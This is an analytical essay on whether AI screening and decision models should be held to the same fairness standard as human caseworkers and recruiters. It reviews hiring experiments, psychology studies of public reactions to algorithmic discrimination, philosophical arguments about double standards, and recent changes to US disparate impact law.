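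| | Recruiters score | AI tool scores |
|---|---|---|
| Live interviews | 40 | 55 |
| Recorded interviews | 37 | 52 |

An employer who switched from live interviews scored by recruiters to recorded interviews scored by the AI tool would shortlist about 12 more women. Recording the interviews lowers the number by about 3, and the tool's scoring raises it by about 15. The dropouts affect the quality of the shortlist much more than women's share of it. Of every 100 applicants with the best CVs, about 70 would sit the live interview and 40 the recorded one, and no scoring tool can select the 30 who left. A vendor could truthfully report that its tool ranks candidates better than recruiters do, and the employer could still end up with weaker candidates. The employer could instead keep live interviews and have the tool read the transcripts.

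### Choices that are too consistent

Language models now also do some of this screening. *Documenting Differences Between Humans and AI in High-Stakes Decisions* (Abril, Rangel and Zanoni, 2025), a study for the Inter-American Development Bank, compared 277 recruiters in Ecuador with GPT-4o mini, a small model that is now well out of date. For each of ten vacancies, a recruiter chose between two fictitious applicants with similar education, experience and age. In most pairs, one applicant was randomly marked as a woman, a Venezuelan migrant, or gay or lesbian. The recruiters believed they were testing recruitment software.

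The researchers ran the model 277 times on the same task and built a scale that measures how closely someone's choices match the model's typical ones. The average run scored 1.77 standard deviations above the average recruiter. Telling the model to act as a particular recruiter, with that person's background, narrowed the difference to 1.53. Also limiting the model to the parts of the file that the recruiter had opened narrowed the difference to 0.80. Simulated recruiters who chose by coin toss were closer still, at 0.30 below the real ones. A mixture of 89% coin-tossers and 11% unprompted models best matched the recruiters' scores.

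The study is better evidence that the model was consistent than that the recruiters were fair. Abril and colleagues suggest that many recruiters came closer to fairness than the model did, because tossing a coin is fair when two applicants are equally good. But the scale measures agreement with the model, so it doesn't quite show this. A recruiter who always rejected migrants where the model had no firm preference would also score low. Other analyses of the same experiment did find unequal treatment by the recruiters.

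Consistency can do harm when many employers use the same model. Suppose a migrant applies for five jobs, each time against an equally good local candidate, and recruiters choose the migrant 45% of the time. The recruiters are biased, but the migrant has a 95% chance of at least one offer (1 − 0.55⁵). If all five employers use a model that scores the local candidate slightly higher, and always choose the higher scorer, the migrant's chance is zero.

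Newer models may choose differently, and developers could make them pick at random between equal candidates. But Jung and colleagues point out that the usual training of a language model doesn't guarantee that its hiring recommendations match how productive people will be. An employer has to test whether they do, as it would with a recruiter's.

### Setting up a fair comparison

To find out whether a model would be fairer than its caseworkers, the housing office should have both screen the same applications independently and flag the same number. Otherwise, the side that flags more applicants will usually send more honest ones to the investigators, even if it ranks them well.

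The office then needs an outcome that neither the model nor the caseworkers influence. Investigators should not know which one a file came from, or they may be stricter with one source. They should also open some unflagged files at random. The office should count people who abandon their application as well as those it screens, because a new online form could have the same effect as the recorded interview.

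The office needs results for every group, but a group's average can hide differences within the group. In the New York data, officers frisked low-risk Hispanic pedestrians more often than low-risk Black ones, but the order was reversed among high-risk pedestrians. The office should also check each caseworker's decisions separately, in case one person accounts for most of the bias.

Testing whether a model treats groups more equally than caseworkers do takes more cases than most pilots have. Suppose caseworkers wrongly flag 10% of citizens and 15% of foreign nationals, while the model wrongly flags 10% of both. If the caseworkers and the model screen different applicants, each needs about 1,250 people from each group, or 5,000 in all, for an 80% chance of detecting that the gap between groups is smaller under the model. Having both screen the same files reduces that number. Amsterdam's pilot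 covered fewer than 1,600 applications.

Caseworkers should keep screening a random share of applications unaided after the model goes live. Applicants change from year to year, and staff who rarely screen without the model may get worse at it, so a human baseline measured before launch will gradually go out of date.

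## How much unfairness people accept from machines and from humans

If the housing office ran such a comparison and found its caseworkers and its model equally unfair, the public might still react differently to the two. Psychologists have studied these reactions mainly with vignettes, short invented stories that differ in one detail, such as whether a person or an algorithm made a decision. In most of these experiments, people are less angry at an algorithm that discriminates than at a person who does, but they lose trust in an algorithm quickly when they see it make mistakes. Whether these reactions are justified is a separate, ethical question.

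### Less anger at a biased algorithm

*Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination* (Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, 2022) reports eight studies with 3,978 participants. Participants typically read about a technology company that hired almost no women as software engineers because the screener gave women's applications lower ratings. Some were told that the screener was a personnel specialist, and others that it was a self-learning algorithm. The table gives average ratings from three of the studies, on a scale from 0 to 100.

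| Rating | Algorithm | Personnel specialist |
|---|---|---|
| The screener was motivated by prejudice | 59 | 75 |
| Outrage at the discrimination | 61 | 73 |
| The company is liable for intentional discrimination | 49 | 67 |
| Outrage at the company before participants learned of the discrimination | 24 | 11 |
| Outrage at the company afterwards | 65 | 60 |

The 12-point difference in outrage at the discrimination is 0.42 standard deviations. This means that a randomly chosen participant who had read about the specialist would be angrier than one from the other group about 62% of the time. Five replications, covering race, age and sex discrimination, found differences of 0.26 to 0.80 standard deviations. The smallest difference came from the largest sample, about 1,500 people chosen to resemble the British population, so it is probably the best guide to the general public.

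In two of the eight studies, the difference was not statistically significant in the planned sample, and the researchers then recruited more people. Doing this raises the risk of a false positive, but chance is unlikely to explain so many results in the same direction.

Bigman and colleagues think people are less angry at an algorithm because they don't believe it dislikes women. When they controlled for how prejudiced participants thought the screener was, the difference in outrage disappeared. They also tested this directly by varying who had written the algorithm. On a seven-point scale, outrage averaged 5.85 for a human screener and 5.52 for an algorithm of unknown origin. Outrage at the algorithm rose to 5.83 if its programmers worked for a company known to be hostile to women, and fell to 4.96 if they worked for an egalitarian one. But participants may simply have disliked the hostile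 company. In another study, describing the algorithm as humanlike made it seem more prejudiced but did not increase outrage, so motive is probably not the whole explanation.

Among 155 employees of Norwegian technology firms, the difference in outrage was larger for those who said they knew more about AI, so ignorance of the technology doesn't explain it either.

The last two rows of the table, however, suggest that a company would gain little by blaming its software. Participants disliked the use of an algorithm even before they learned that it discriminated. Learning of the discrimination then raised their outrage at the company by 41 points if an algorithm was responsible and 49 points if a person was. They ended up about equally angry in both cases, and the remaining difference could be due to chance.

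The gap in liability (0.61 standard deviations) is larger than the gap in outrage. But the researchers had told participants that this kind of lawsuit requires proof of intentional prejudice, so participants who thought an algorithm had no intentions were partly just applying that rule. The researchers did not ask about disparate impact claims, which don't require intent. All the participants in the liability study were men, because the researchers wanted the views of people the discrimination had not harmed. Women may be less forgiving of algorithms. In the British sample, men were clearly less outraged by the algorithm than by the person, while the difference among women was borderline.

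### Accepting bad news

*For Me or Against Me?* (Choi and Chao, 2024) reports six experiments in which 2,794 participants imagined being affected by a decision. In one, business students at an Asian university imagined a dispute with another intern over who deserved a job offer and credit for a project. Either a personnel manager with ten years' experience or an AI system trained on ten years of personnel data settled the dispute.

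Students who lost rated the AI 0.72 points fairer than the manager on a seven-point scale. American workers who imagined losing a bonus rated it 0.53 points fairer. When participants won, any difference between the AI and the manager was small enough to be due to chance. Whether participants won or lost affected their ratings much more than who decided, since losing lowered the manager's rating by 1.84 points among the students and 2.35 among the workers.

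In another scenario, participants imagined being an employee who had caused a car accident while speeding to cover a colleague's shift. Those who imagined being dismissed thought the AI was fairer than the manager, which made them more willing to accept the decision. This effect did not appear among those who imagined being suspended for three months or let off. The same pattern appeared in a second sample of mostly Europeans and Africans.

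One experiment had students do a real task, clicking on dots as they appeared on a screen. The researchers told every student that their practice round was unsatisfactory and that they had to do five more. Students who thought an AI had judged them considered the judgement fairer, and those who considered it fairer did better in the final round. This is weaker evidence that being judged by an AI improves performance than a direct difference in scores between the two groups would be.

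Choi and Chao think the AI had an advantage because it seemed unemotional. The advantage disappeared when they reminded participants that AI often reproduces human bias. In an article for managers, they warn employers against using AI to make people accept unfair decisions, and say the main risk is that people will give up rather than rebel. This also makes complaints a poor way to compare a model with caseworkers. If applicants are less likely to challenge a model, it could receive fewer complaints even if it makes just as many unfair decisions.

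*Thumbs Up or Down* reports eleven studies in which consumers reacted less positively to a favourable decision, such as an acceptance, if it came from an algorithm rather than a human. They found it easier to take personal credit for an acceptance from a human. The difference was smaller for rejections. Similarly, Bigman and colleagues found that a company that hired unusually many women got less praise if an algorithm was responsible (42 points out of 100) than if a person was (51). Algorithms therefore seem to weaken people's reactions, both positive and negative.

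*Ruled by robots* (Chugunova and Luhan, 2024) reports an online experiment on whether people prefer a human or an algorithm to decide how to redistribute money. More than 60% preferred the algorithm, but worry about human bias did not explain this. Participants still viewed the decisions made by humans more favourably.

### The order of the questions

How much people worry about discrimination by AI also depends on whether they have just been thinking about discrimination by humans. *Drawing attention to the limitations of human decision making* (University of Exeter, 2026) describes a survey by Florian Stoeckel and colleagues of about 11,000 people in eight European countries. Respondents rated how likely they were to face discrimination when applying for a public-sector job, once if AI ran the process and once if human recruiters did. A randomly chosen half answered the question about humans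 first.

People who had considered human recruiters first were less worried about AI. The university's second announcement, *Thinking about AI can make people more critical of human decision-makers*, reports that those who had considered AI first became more worried about human recruiters.

Suppose 50% of people worry about whichever decision maker they are asked about first, and being asked about second lowers worry about AI by 5 points but raises worry about humans by 5 points. Of the people asked about humans first, 50% would worry about humans and 45% about AI. Of those asked about AI first, 50% would worry about AI and 55% about humans. AI would look better in both surveys, even though the first answers show no difference between AI and humans.

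The university reports the direction of the shifts but not their size. With about 5,500 people in each half, a simple comparison would have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of only 0.05 standard deviations, so a statistically significant shift could still be very small.

Older polls fit this pattern loosely. *Like Human, Like Algorithm* (Sarial-Abi and Giannetti, 2026) cites a 2018 Pew survey in which 67% of American adults were concerned about the fairness of algorithmic decisions. But Choi and Chao report that when Pew asked in 2022 about AI in hiring and performance reviews, 54% of those who saw racial discrimination there as a problem thought AI would make things fairer, and only 13% thought it would make them worse. The second question invites a comparison with human employers, which may partly explain the difference, but the two polls also covered different uses of algorithms.

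Stoeckel warns that people who want the public to accept AI could point to human failings instead of showing that a particular system is fair. A housing office that publishes its caseworkers' error rates to justify using a model should therefore publish the model's error rates too.

### One mistake and out

Other research finds that people judge machines more harshly. Algorithm aversion is a reluctance to rely on an algorithm even when it performs better than a person. *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy* (Mok, Nanda and Anderson, 2023) reviews earlier experiments suggesting that people are more sensitive to an algorithm's errors than to a human's, especially early ones. If a model wrongly flags 80 applicants a year and caseworkers wrongly flag 100, dropping the model after its first visible mistake means 20 more needless investigations a year.

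Mok and colleagues tested whether the same thing happens to judgements of fairness. They showed 179 Americans ten loan applicants, each with a prediction of whether the person would repay, and then revealed whether the person had. The researchers attributed the same predictions to either a credit analyst or a statistical model. Four of the ten predictions were wrong, always to the applicant's disadvantage. In the unbiased version, the mistakes affected two men and two women. In the biased version, they affected all four women who had repaid.

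Participants rated the model's predictions 0.33 standard deviations less fair than the analyst's, and their willingness to have their own bank use the model was 0.53 standard deviations lower. Before the first mistake, there was no clear difference between the two. Participants rated the biased analyst about as highly as the unbiased model, and two who had seen the biased analyst described the analyst as fair.

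The gap between ratings of the model and the analyst widened significantly after a biased first mistake but not after an unbiased one. Mok and colleagues conclude that people punish a model more for bias. This is uncertain because each version of the experiment had only about 45 people, and ratings also fell further for the model than for the analyst after unbiased mistakes, though not by enough to rule out chance.

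### Why the results differ

Much of the conflict disappears if anger and trust are separate reactions. Anger depends on why somebody did something, while trust depends on what they are likely to do next. People distrust a car with faulty brakes without thinking it malicious. Participants in one of Bigman and colleagues' studies had both reactions. They thought it less acceptable for an algorithm than for a person to screen applications (57 points against 73), but discrimination by the algorithm increased their anger less than discrimination by a person did.

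Acceptance also depends on whether people see the mistakes. Choi and Chao's participants learned that they had lost but not whether the decision was correct, and they gave the AI credit for being impartial. A reminder about biased AI removed that credit. Mok and colleagues' participants saw the correct answer every time, and began to rate the model lower after its first error.

Who is harmed explains less of the difference, because Bigman and colleagues and Mok and colleagues both asked about harm to other people and reached opposite results. But members of the group that is discriminated against may care how the discrimination came about. Sarial-Abi and Giannetti studied racial minorities, women and older adults, using one existing dataset and four experiments. These participants reacted more negatively to a company if its algorithm discriminated because of unrepresentative training data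 or proxies such as postal codes. Discrimination based on statistics about the group did not have this effect. The researchers argue that using a proxy resembles the way people stereotype each other, for example by judging someone's intelligence from their accent. If so, people may no longer judge an algorithm more leniently than a prejudiced person when it seems to stereotype in the same way.

These results don't fit very well with another explanation researchers have suggested, that people trust algorithms with numerical tasks but not with subjective ones, such as judging humour. Mok and colleagues' participants preferred the analyst for predicting loan repayment, even though that is a numerical task. Most of Chugunova and Luhan's participants wanted an algorithm to redistribute money, despite the moral questions involved.

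People accept algorithms more readily if they keep some control over them, so human involvement probably affects trust. But the difference in anger at algorithms and at humans also appears without it. In Bigman and colleagues' main scenario, a committee of executives made the final choice, but the replications found the same difference when the algorithm made the hiring decision itself.

### Algorithms that favour disadvantaged groups

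A fairness fix can itself provoke objections, particularly if it openly treats groups differently. In *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025) asked 1,193 Americans about algorithms that help with hiring or bail decisions. A "fair" algorithm treated similar people alike whatever their group. An "affirmative" one favoured groups that had suffered past discrimination, and a "discriminatory" one favoured historically privileged groups. The descriptions participants read did not use the words "affirmative" or "discriminatory".

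Participants of all political leanings liked the fair algorithm best and disliked the discriminatory one, but they disagreed about the affirmative one. In hiring, liberals rated it about as highly as the fair algorithm, while conservatives rated it about as badly as the discriminatory one. In bail decisions, opinions divided more clearly by race, with white participants more negative than others. Telling participants about past injustice before they answered made no detectable difference.

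Lima and colleagues attribute the disagreement to different beliefs about who is marginalised. For example, liberals were more likely to name racial minorities, and white participants in the bail study were less likely to. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not test whether changing people's beliefs would change their attitudes. The study also had no human decision maker, so it can't show whether people would object less to a caseworker who favoured the same groups.

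Separate thresholds for each group are the fix most likely to provoke this disagreement. Reweighting may be easier to defend to the public, because the finished model does not use an applicant's group. But people might also object to reweighting if they knew how the weights worked, which the study did not cover.

### From stories to real decisions

Reading about an invented company is very different from losing a job or having an investigator visit. Real applicants may not know whether a person or a model turned them down. In their first experiment, Choi and Chao excluded 66 of 243 students, some because they could not recall what the decision was or who had made it. Excluding them makes sense in an experiment about the decision maker, but it leaves out people who pay little attention to who decides. The stories also present the discrimination as fact, whereas in real cases it is often disputed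 or never discovered.

People can react less strongly to machines in what they do than in what they say. In the hiring experiment by Avery and colleagues, telling real applicants that AI would score their interview made no clear difference to how many completed it. Bigman and colleagues collected their data before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and attitudes may have changed since then.

None of these experiments varied the size of the unfairness to find out how much people would tolerate. The company in Bigman and colleagues' study hired almost no women, and the biased predictor in Mok and colleagues' study wrongly rejected every woman who would have repaid. A housing office is more likely to face a choice between caseworkers with a gap of 5 percentage points between groups and a model with a gap of 3. Researchers could study that choice by describing the same caseworkers to every participant,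 varying the model's gap from 0 to 10 points across participants, and finding the gap at which half would rather keep the caseworkers.

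## Arguments over the standard automated decisions should meet

Suppose the housing office finds that its caseworkers wrongly flag honest foreign nationals 5 percentage points more often than honest citizens, and that the model's gap is 3 points. If both wrongly flag citizens at the same rate and 10,000 honest foreign nationals apply each year, the caseworkers will put 200 more of them through a needless investigation than the model would. Many writers on algorithms think this is reason enough to use the model, even though it discriminates too. Their argument runs as follows:

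1. Someone or something has to decide whom to investigate.
2. The present human process discriminates by some amount.
3. The model would discriminate less.
4. So an office that refuses the model keeps discrimination it could have avoided.

Bambauer and Zarsky (2025) defend a version of this argument in *Fair-Enough AI*. They complain that critics who find bias in a model often want to restore human judgement without checking whether it is any better. The University of Texas computer science department went back to human judgement in this way after complaints about its admissions algorithm. They argue that anyone who proposes a ban should first check that the existing process does not have the same fault.

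Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Sunstein argued in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018) that discrimination is easier to prove in an algorithm than in a person, because an investigator can examine the algorithm's data and the outcome it was built to predict, change one detail and run the algorithm again. Bambauer and Zarsky quote their point that an algorithm "makes it possible to quantify the tradeoffs". An employer can calculate how much accuracy it would lose by narrowing a gap between groups, which is hard to do with recruiters. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein later argued in *Noise* (2021) that human decisions also vary far too much from one decision maker to the next.

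These benefits depend on access to the evidence. Researchers could trace the bias in the American health algorithm because they had a hospital's scores and records, but a rejected applicant has no such data. Kleinberg and his co-authors accept this and say the law must require firms to keep the evidence and open it to inspection.

### Lotteries, queues and better forms

The first premise is true only if the office has to pick people out. Bambauer and Zarsky advise designers to ask first whether a lottery or a queue would work instead. Airports, for example, scan everyone's bags, even though some passengers are more likely than others to carry something forbidden.

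A lottery can find far fewer errors than a model, though. In the invented table of 1,000 applicants, investigating the 300 people the model flagged found 180 errors, while investigating 300 people at random would find about 84. A lottery would also level down, because honest applicants in group A would become as likely to be investigated as those in group B already were. It makes more sense where the scores are barely better than chance, or where the office can accept finding fewer errors in order to treat everybody the same.

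The office might also need fewer investigations. The computer scientist Hilde Weerts told Cursor that a well-built fraud model is so expensive to develop and run that preventing fraud might be a better use of the money. A clearer application form would prevent some honest mistakes too.

### Which humans, and which measure

The second premise requires a measured human baseline, which few offices have, and a decision about which humans to measure. *Two Reasons for Subjecting Medical AI Systems to Lower Standards than Humans* (Mainz, Munch and Bjerring, 2023) compares a medical AI system with the best clinician who is reasonably available. The choice of humans can change whether the model comes out ahead. If one caseworker out of ten accounts for an office's entire 3-point gap, a model with a 2-point gap does better than the office as a whole but worse than the other nine caseworkers, and the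 office would do better to move that one caseworker to other work than to adopt the model.

The third premise compares gaps on one measure for one pair of groups. A model might narrow the gap for foreign nationals from 5 points to 3 but widen the gap between parents and other applicants from 1 point to 4. With 2,000 honest foreign nationals and 6,000 honest parents, the extra needless investigations would fall from 100 to 60 in the first group and rise from 60 to 240 in the second. Calling that less discrimination overall requires deciding how to weigh the two groups. Similarly, if a model narrows the gap in false positive rates but widens the gap in false discovery rates, someone has to decide how to weigh the two measures.

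A model also has to reduce discrimination when people use it, and a laboratory comparison cannot show whether it does. Bambauer and Zarsky interpret the research as showing that algorithms tend to reduce bias in practice. One study they cite found that a lender could have raised its profits and eliminated bias by following machine predictions instead of its loan examiners. But another study they cite, by Megan Stevenson, fits this interpretation poorly. She examined a law that required judges to consider risk scores before deciding on pretrial detention. Detention fell at first, but judges gradually returned to their old habits, and she found no promising reduction in the racial gap.

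Even if all three premises hold, they show only that the model is better than the office's current process. A corrected model or retrained caseworkers might be better still. Some complaints also don't depend on comparison. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes unfairness between people from treating someone worse than they are owed, regardless of what happens to others. An honest applicant whose benefit stops because the model misread a payslip has the second kind of complaint, even if a caseworker would have made more such mistakes. The comparative argument is a strong reason not to return to a human process that nobody has examined, but it gives little reason to stop improving the model.

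### The double standard over transparency

Philosophers have had a parallel dispute about transparency, meaning how far people can find out why a decision came out as it did. Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that critics of opaque AI apply a double standard. Hill's *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* sets out their reasoning in two steps. First, opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as people, because people act on hunches and afterwards give reasons that do not match how they decided. Second, if that much transparency is good enough in people, it is good enough in machines. Zerilli and colleagues also argue that bias cannot by itself justify a stricter transparency standard for machines, since it is not unique to them. They suggest that compulsory software upgrades could serve the same purpose as compulsory training for professionals.

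One reply is that if a machine fails because of a technical detail, nobody will understand the failure without knowing how the machine works inside, and an account of its apparent reasons will not help. There are also limits on how far an employer may probe a caseworker's mind, because people have a right to privacy that software lacks.

Hill rejects the second step. Human reasoning may be hidden, but it evolved slowly and works much the same way in everybody, so its results are fairly predictable. AI systems change quickly, learn from different data and pursue different goals. Hill expects people to go on being racist in familiar ways, but worries that AI will be racist in new ways that are harder to detect. A machine only as transparent as a person could therefore be more dangerous.

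Hill has a point that automated decisions can have unfamiliar faults. Few people would have guessed that a health programme would favour White patients because it predicted costs accurately. But Hill counts the proofs that fairness measures conflict as evidence of a new kind of unfairness, and those proofs apply equally to caseworkers' flags. Human decision makers are also less uniform than Hill suggests, as the differences between New York's bail judges show.

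Some of this argument applies to fairness. If an office rejects a model for a fault that its caseworkers have to a greater degree, it owes people a further reason, and the risk of unfamiliar faults could be one. The second step does not apply, because people broadly accept that a caseworker cannot fully explain a hunch but have never agreed that caseworkers may discriminate. The law forbids discrimination, which continues partly because it is so hard to prove. A 5-point gap in caseworkers' decisions does not show that anyone thinks such a gap is acceptable.

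### Ten employers and one model

People who want a stricter standard for machines often argue first that one faulty model can affect a whole country. But a model that replaces a hundred caseworkers does no more harm than they did if it has the same gap between groups and handles the same files. The harm grows if screening comes to cost so little that the office does more of it. For example, if caseworkers check 10,000 honest applicants and wrongly flag 5%, they cause 500 needless investigations. A model that wrongly flags only 3% causes 1,500 if it checks 50,000.

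Errors that decision-makers share are a more serious problem. Suppose a qualified applicant applies to ten employers, each of which wrongly rejects 30% of qualified applicants. The applicant will get three rejections on average whether or not the employers make the same mistakes, but is more likely to be rejected by all ten if they do.

| How the ten employers decide | Chance that all ten reject | Shut out, per million qualified applicants |
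|---|---|---|
| All independently | 0.3¹⁰ | about 6 |
| Five share a model, five decide independently | 0.3⁶ | 729 |
| Two unrelated models, five employers each | 0.3² | 90,000 |
| All share one model | 0.3 | 300,000 |

In *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue that an arbitrary decision by one employer is not usually a moral problem, but that arbitrariness becomes one when the same algorithm, or several built from the same data, arbitrarily shuts a person out of a large share of opportunities.

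The top row understates how many people human employers shut out, because employers may share a prejudice. If each employer wrongly rejects half of the qualified migrants and 10% of an equal number of qualified locals, the average rate of wrongful rejection is still 30%, but about 490 people per million are rejected by every employer, nearly all of them migrants. That is about 80 times the figure for independent mistakes, but far below 300,000. The bottom row is also an extreme case, because employers can set different thresholds or ask for different documents.

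A comparison of average gaps would miss this harm. A shared model could be less biased than the recruiters at each of the ten firms and still leave more people without any offer. This seems the best reason for a stricter standard, but it applies to models that many institutions share, and hardly at all to a model used by one small office. Employers could reduce the problem by using different models that are equally accurate but make different mistakes.

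Machines are also supposed to be easier to correct than people. An office can change a threshold in a day, while changing the habits of a hundred caseworkers may take years. This is a good reason to require easy corrections, but not to go back to caseworkers whose decisions show a larger gap. Amsterdam's experience also suggests that many corrections are harder than they look.

Automation can also make it harder to hold someone responsible for discrimination. A caseworker who turns people away because of their nationality can lose their job. When a model does it, the office can blame the vendor, the vendor can blame the old records, and the caseworker can blame the score. The law is sometimes clearer. The National Law Review notes that Title VII, the main American statute on job discrimination, covers AI hiring tools like any other selection procedure, so employers cannot escape it by buying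 software. But a rejected applicant may never learn that a model was involved. An office could reduce the problem by naming one official who answers for the model's results and can switch it off.

### Accepting a less accurate machine

Mainz and colleagues argue the opposite, that a machine may sometimes be held to a lower standard than a person. They discuss accuracy in medicine and give two reasons, cost and speed. A cheaper system frees money for other patients. For example, a study of screening for diabetic eye disease in Singapore projected savings of about $15 million a year by 2050 with no loss of accuracy.

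A hypothetical example about sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection, shows how a faster system can save more lives despite being less accurate. Clinicians assess 100 patients and get 90 right, with 5 missed cases and 5 false alarms. For the same number of patients, an AI system gets 80 right, with 10 missed cases and 10 false alarms, but it decides earlier. Fifteen of the clinicians' patients die, 5 because nobody spotted the sepsis and 10 because the diagnosis came too late. In the AI system's group, only the 10 patients it missed die. In real cases, each hour of delay raises the risk of death from sepsis by roughly 8%, and an existing system called Sepsis Watch can predict its onset a median of five hours before the usual signs appear.

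The argument holds only if delay is very harmful and unnecessary treatment does little harm. Antibiotics and fluids are fairly safe for an individual patient. An unannounced home visit from a benefits investigator is not comparably harmless, so the argument would not excuse an inaccurate fraud model. It could support a quick, rough model that offers people help with their forms. Mainz and colleagues add that the savings must go towards something important enough, since a health service should not let cancer patients die to treat many more headaches.

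They suspect that cost and speed also justify a lower standard of fairness, but leave the question open. Their own example shows why that claim needs a separate argument. Suppose 8 of the clinicians' 15 deaths are in group A and 7 in group B. If the AI system's 10 deaths are split 4 in group A and 6 in group B, the gap widens from 1 to 2, but both groups are better off, and rejecting the system to keep the smaller gap would be levelling down. If the split is 2 and 8, five fewer people die in total, but one more dies in group B, and speed does not explain why group B should accept that.

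### Fair enough

Bambauer and Zarsky would let designers decide how to balance accuracy, equal treatment and privacy, provided they do so openly. They imagine a court choosing between three risk scores. The first is fairly accurate but exaggerates the risk posed by Black and male defendants more often. The second has equal error rates across groups, though all are slightly higher than the first's. The third is as accurate as the first and has equal error rates, but it uses much more sensitive personal data. Government guidance typically lists accuracy, equal treatment and privacy as goals without ranking them, so a critic can find fault with whichever score the court picks.

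They propose tolerating a range of answers. Where the law does not rank the values, a model is "fair enough" if its designers considered the trade-offs carefully and the model is not needlessly bad in any respect. A fault is needless if the designers knew of it or could reasonably have found it, and could have corrected it without making something else much worse. The health algorithm fails this test because a better target made it fairer without making anything else much worse. They want designers to write down their reasons, and they would apply the same ethical questions to human systems.

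This proposal is more useful than demanding a model with no faults, and it would have caught several of the bad fixes described earlier, such as a penalty that made cancer screening worse for both groups. But it sets no number, so the housing office cannot use it to decide whether a 3-point gap is tolerable. It also lets the developer rank the values, though the developer's losses and interests differ from those of the people affected by the model's errors. A company could consider a trade-off carefully and still settle it in its own favour. The proposal would be easier to accept for a public body if elected officials chose the ranking and published it before anyone saw which groups lost.

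### What American law compares a model with

Under American disparate impact law, a model's legality does not generally depend on whether it is fairer than the people it replaced. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) explains how a case proceeds. A rejected applicant first shows that a practice produces a disparity, for instance that a lender approves women less often than men. The lender can answer that the practice meets a legitimate business need, such as predicting who will repay. The applicant can still win by presenting a less discriminatory alternative, which is a practice that meets the need equally well with a smaller disparity.

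Such alternatives often exist, because models can be equally accurate overall but give different decisions for individuals. In the table below, 100 men and 100 women apply for a loan, and 60 in each group would repay it.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Men approved | 70 (55 repay, 15 default) | 62 (51 repay, 11 default) |
| Women approved | 50 (45 repay, 5 default) | 58 (49 repay, 9 default) |
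| Gap in approval rates | 20 points | 4 points |
| Total repaid and defaulted | 100 and 20 | 100 and 20 |
| Correct decisions | 160 of 200 | 160 of 200 |

A lender that used Model 1 when Model 2 was available would not have a complete defence in court just because its old loan officers had a gap of 30 points. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosophers Lazar and Stone defend a similar test on moral grounds. They hold that a model is unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its designers could improve that accuracy without unreasonably worsening predictions for the advantaged group.

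Proving that an alternative is better is difficult. A lender has no repayment records for the people its model rejects, so a court might measure accuracy on the lender's old records and disparity on its new applicants. Laufer and colleagues show that a useless rule can pass this test perfectly. The rule approves everyone in the old records who repaid, rejects everyone there who did not, and approves every new applicant, which would ruin the lender. It has perfect accuracy on the old records and no disparity among the new applicants.

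A complex model can memorise old cases in ways that are hard to spot. Developers guard against this by testing on data they held back, but no such data may be left by the time of a lawsuit. Laufer and colleagues conclude that courts cannot rely on measured results alone and have to judge whether an alternative model could reasonably be expected to work on future applicants. An alternative much more complicated than the lender's own model should arouse suspicion.

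They also asked how hard it is to find an alternative. Finding the best one can take an impractical amount of computation in the worst case. But a firm doesn't need the best one, and simply generating many models at random sometimes produced a smaller disparity on new data with no loss of performance. So a firm can't reasonably claim that the search is impossible, though it may fairly say that it looked and found nothing.

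### When a fix is itself discrimination

A firm that tries to narrow a gap between racial groups has to consider race, but American law forbids treating people differently because of race. Employers have the least freedom to adjust thresholds. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 bars them from using different cut-off scores on employment tests according to race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, which rules out one of the most common ways to adjust a model's output in hiring.

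The leading case is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). The fire department in New Haven, Connecticut, gave a promotion exam on which white firefighters did better than others. The city threw out the results because it feared a disparate impact claim. The Supreme Court ruled that this was itself racial discrimination, because the city lacked a strong basis in evidence for thinking it would lose such a claim. The Court also said that, before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it so that everyone has a fair opportunity.

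That distinction suggests choosing Model 2 before anyone applies is safer than discarding Model 1's results afterwards. Reweighting is somewhere in between, because it uses group membership in training but not in the finished model's decisions.

The Justice Department now takes a much stricter view. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a formal opinion by its Office of Legal Counsel for the federal employment regulator, holds that even a race-neutral action is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. On that view, reweighting by race would be hard to defend, and choosing Model 2 for its smaller racial gap might be too. Yet the same opinion requires a plaintiff to identify an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact. An employer could therefore face a claim whether it rejects such a model or adopts it to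 reduce the racial gap. Neither risk arises if the employer has an ordinary reason for the change, such as replacing a label that measures the wrong thing.

### The American position in December 2026

The opinion, dated 9 June 2026, is part of a wider federal retreat. It concludes that disparate impact liability covers only practices that reflect a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination, and that employers need only show that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose. The Justice Department says businesses can therefore use aptitude tests, criminal background checks and SAT scores without fear of breaking the law merely because groups get different results. An AI hiring tool with any plausible connection to the job would probably meet that standard too.

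The employment regulator, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), had already told its offices to close all investigations based on disparate impact by the end of September 2025, according to Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). A former Amazon driver, who had complained that delivery quotas effectively denied workers bathroom breaks, sued the agency for dropping her case. In July 2026 the EEOC also withdrew its 1979 guidelines on affirmative action. Employers had been able to defend themselves by showing that they relied on the guidelines in good faith, according to Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026). A company whose fix openly favours a disadvantaged group no longer has that protection.

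The CFPB, the federal consumer finance regulator, changed its lending rules effective 21 July 2026. The rules now state that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not provide for disparate impact liability, as Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports, and they restrict credit programmes designed for disadvantaged groups. The Federal Trade Commission also stopped enforcing disparate impact claims, according to Berry's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026).

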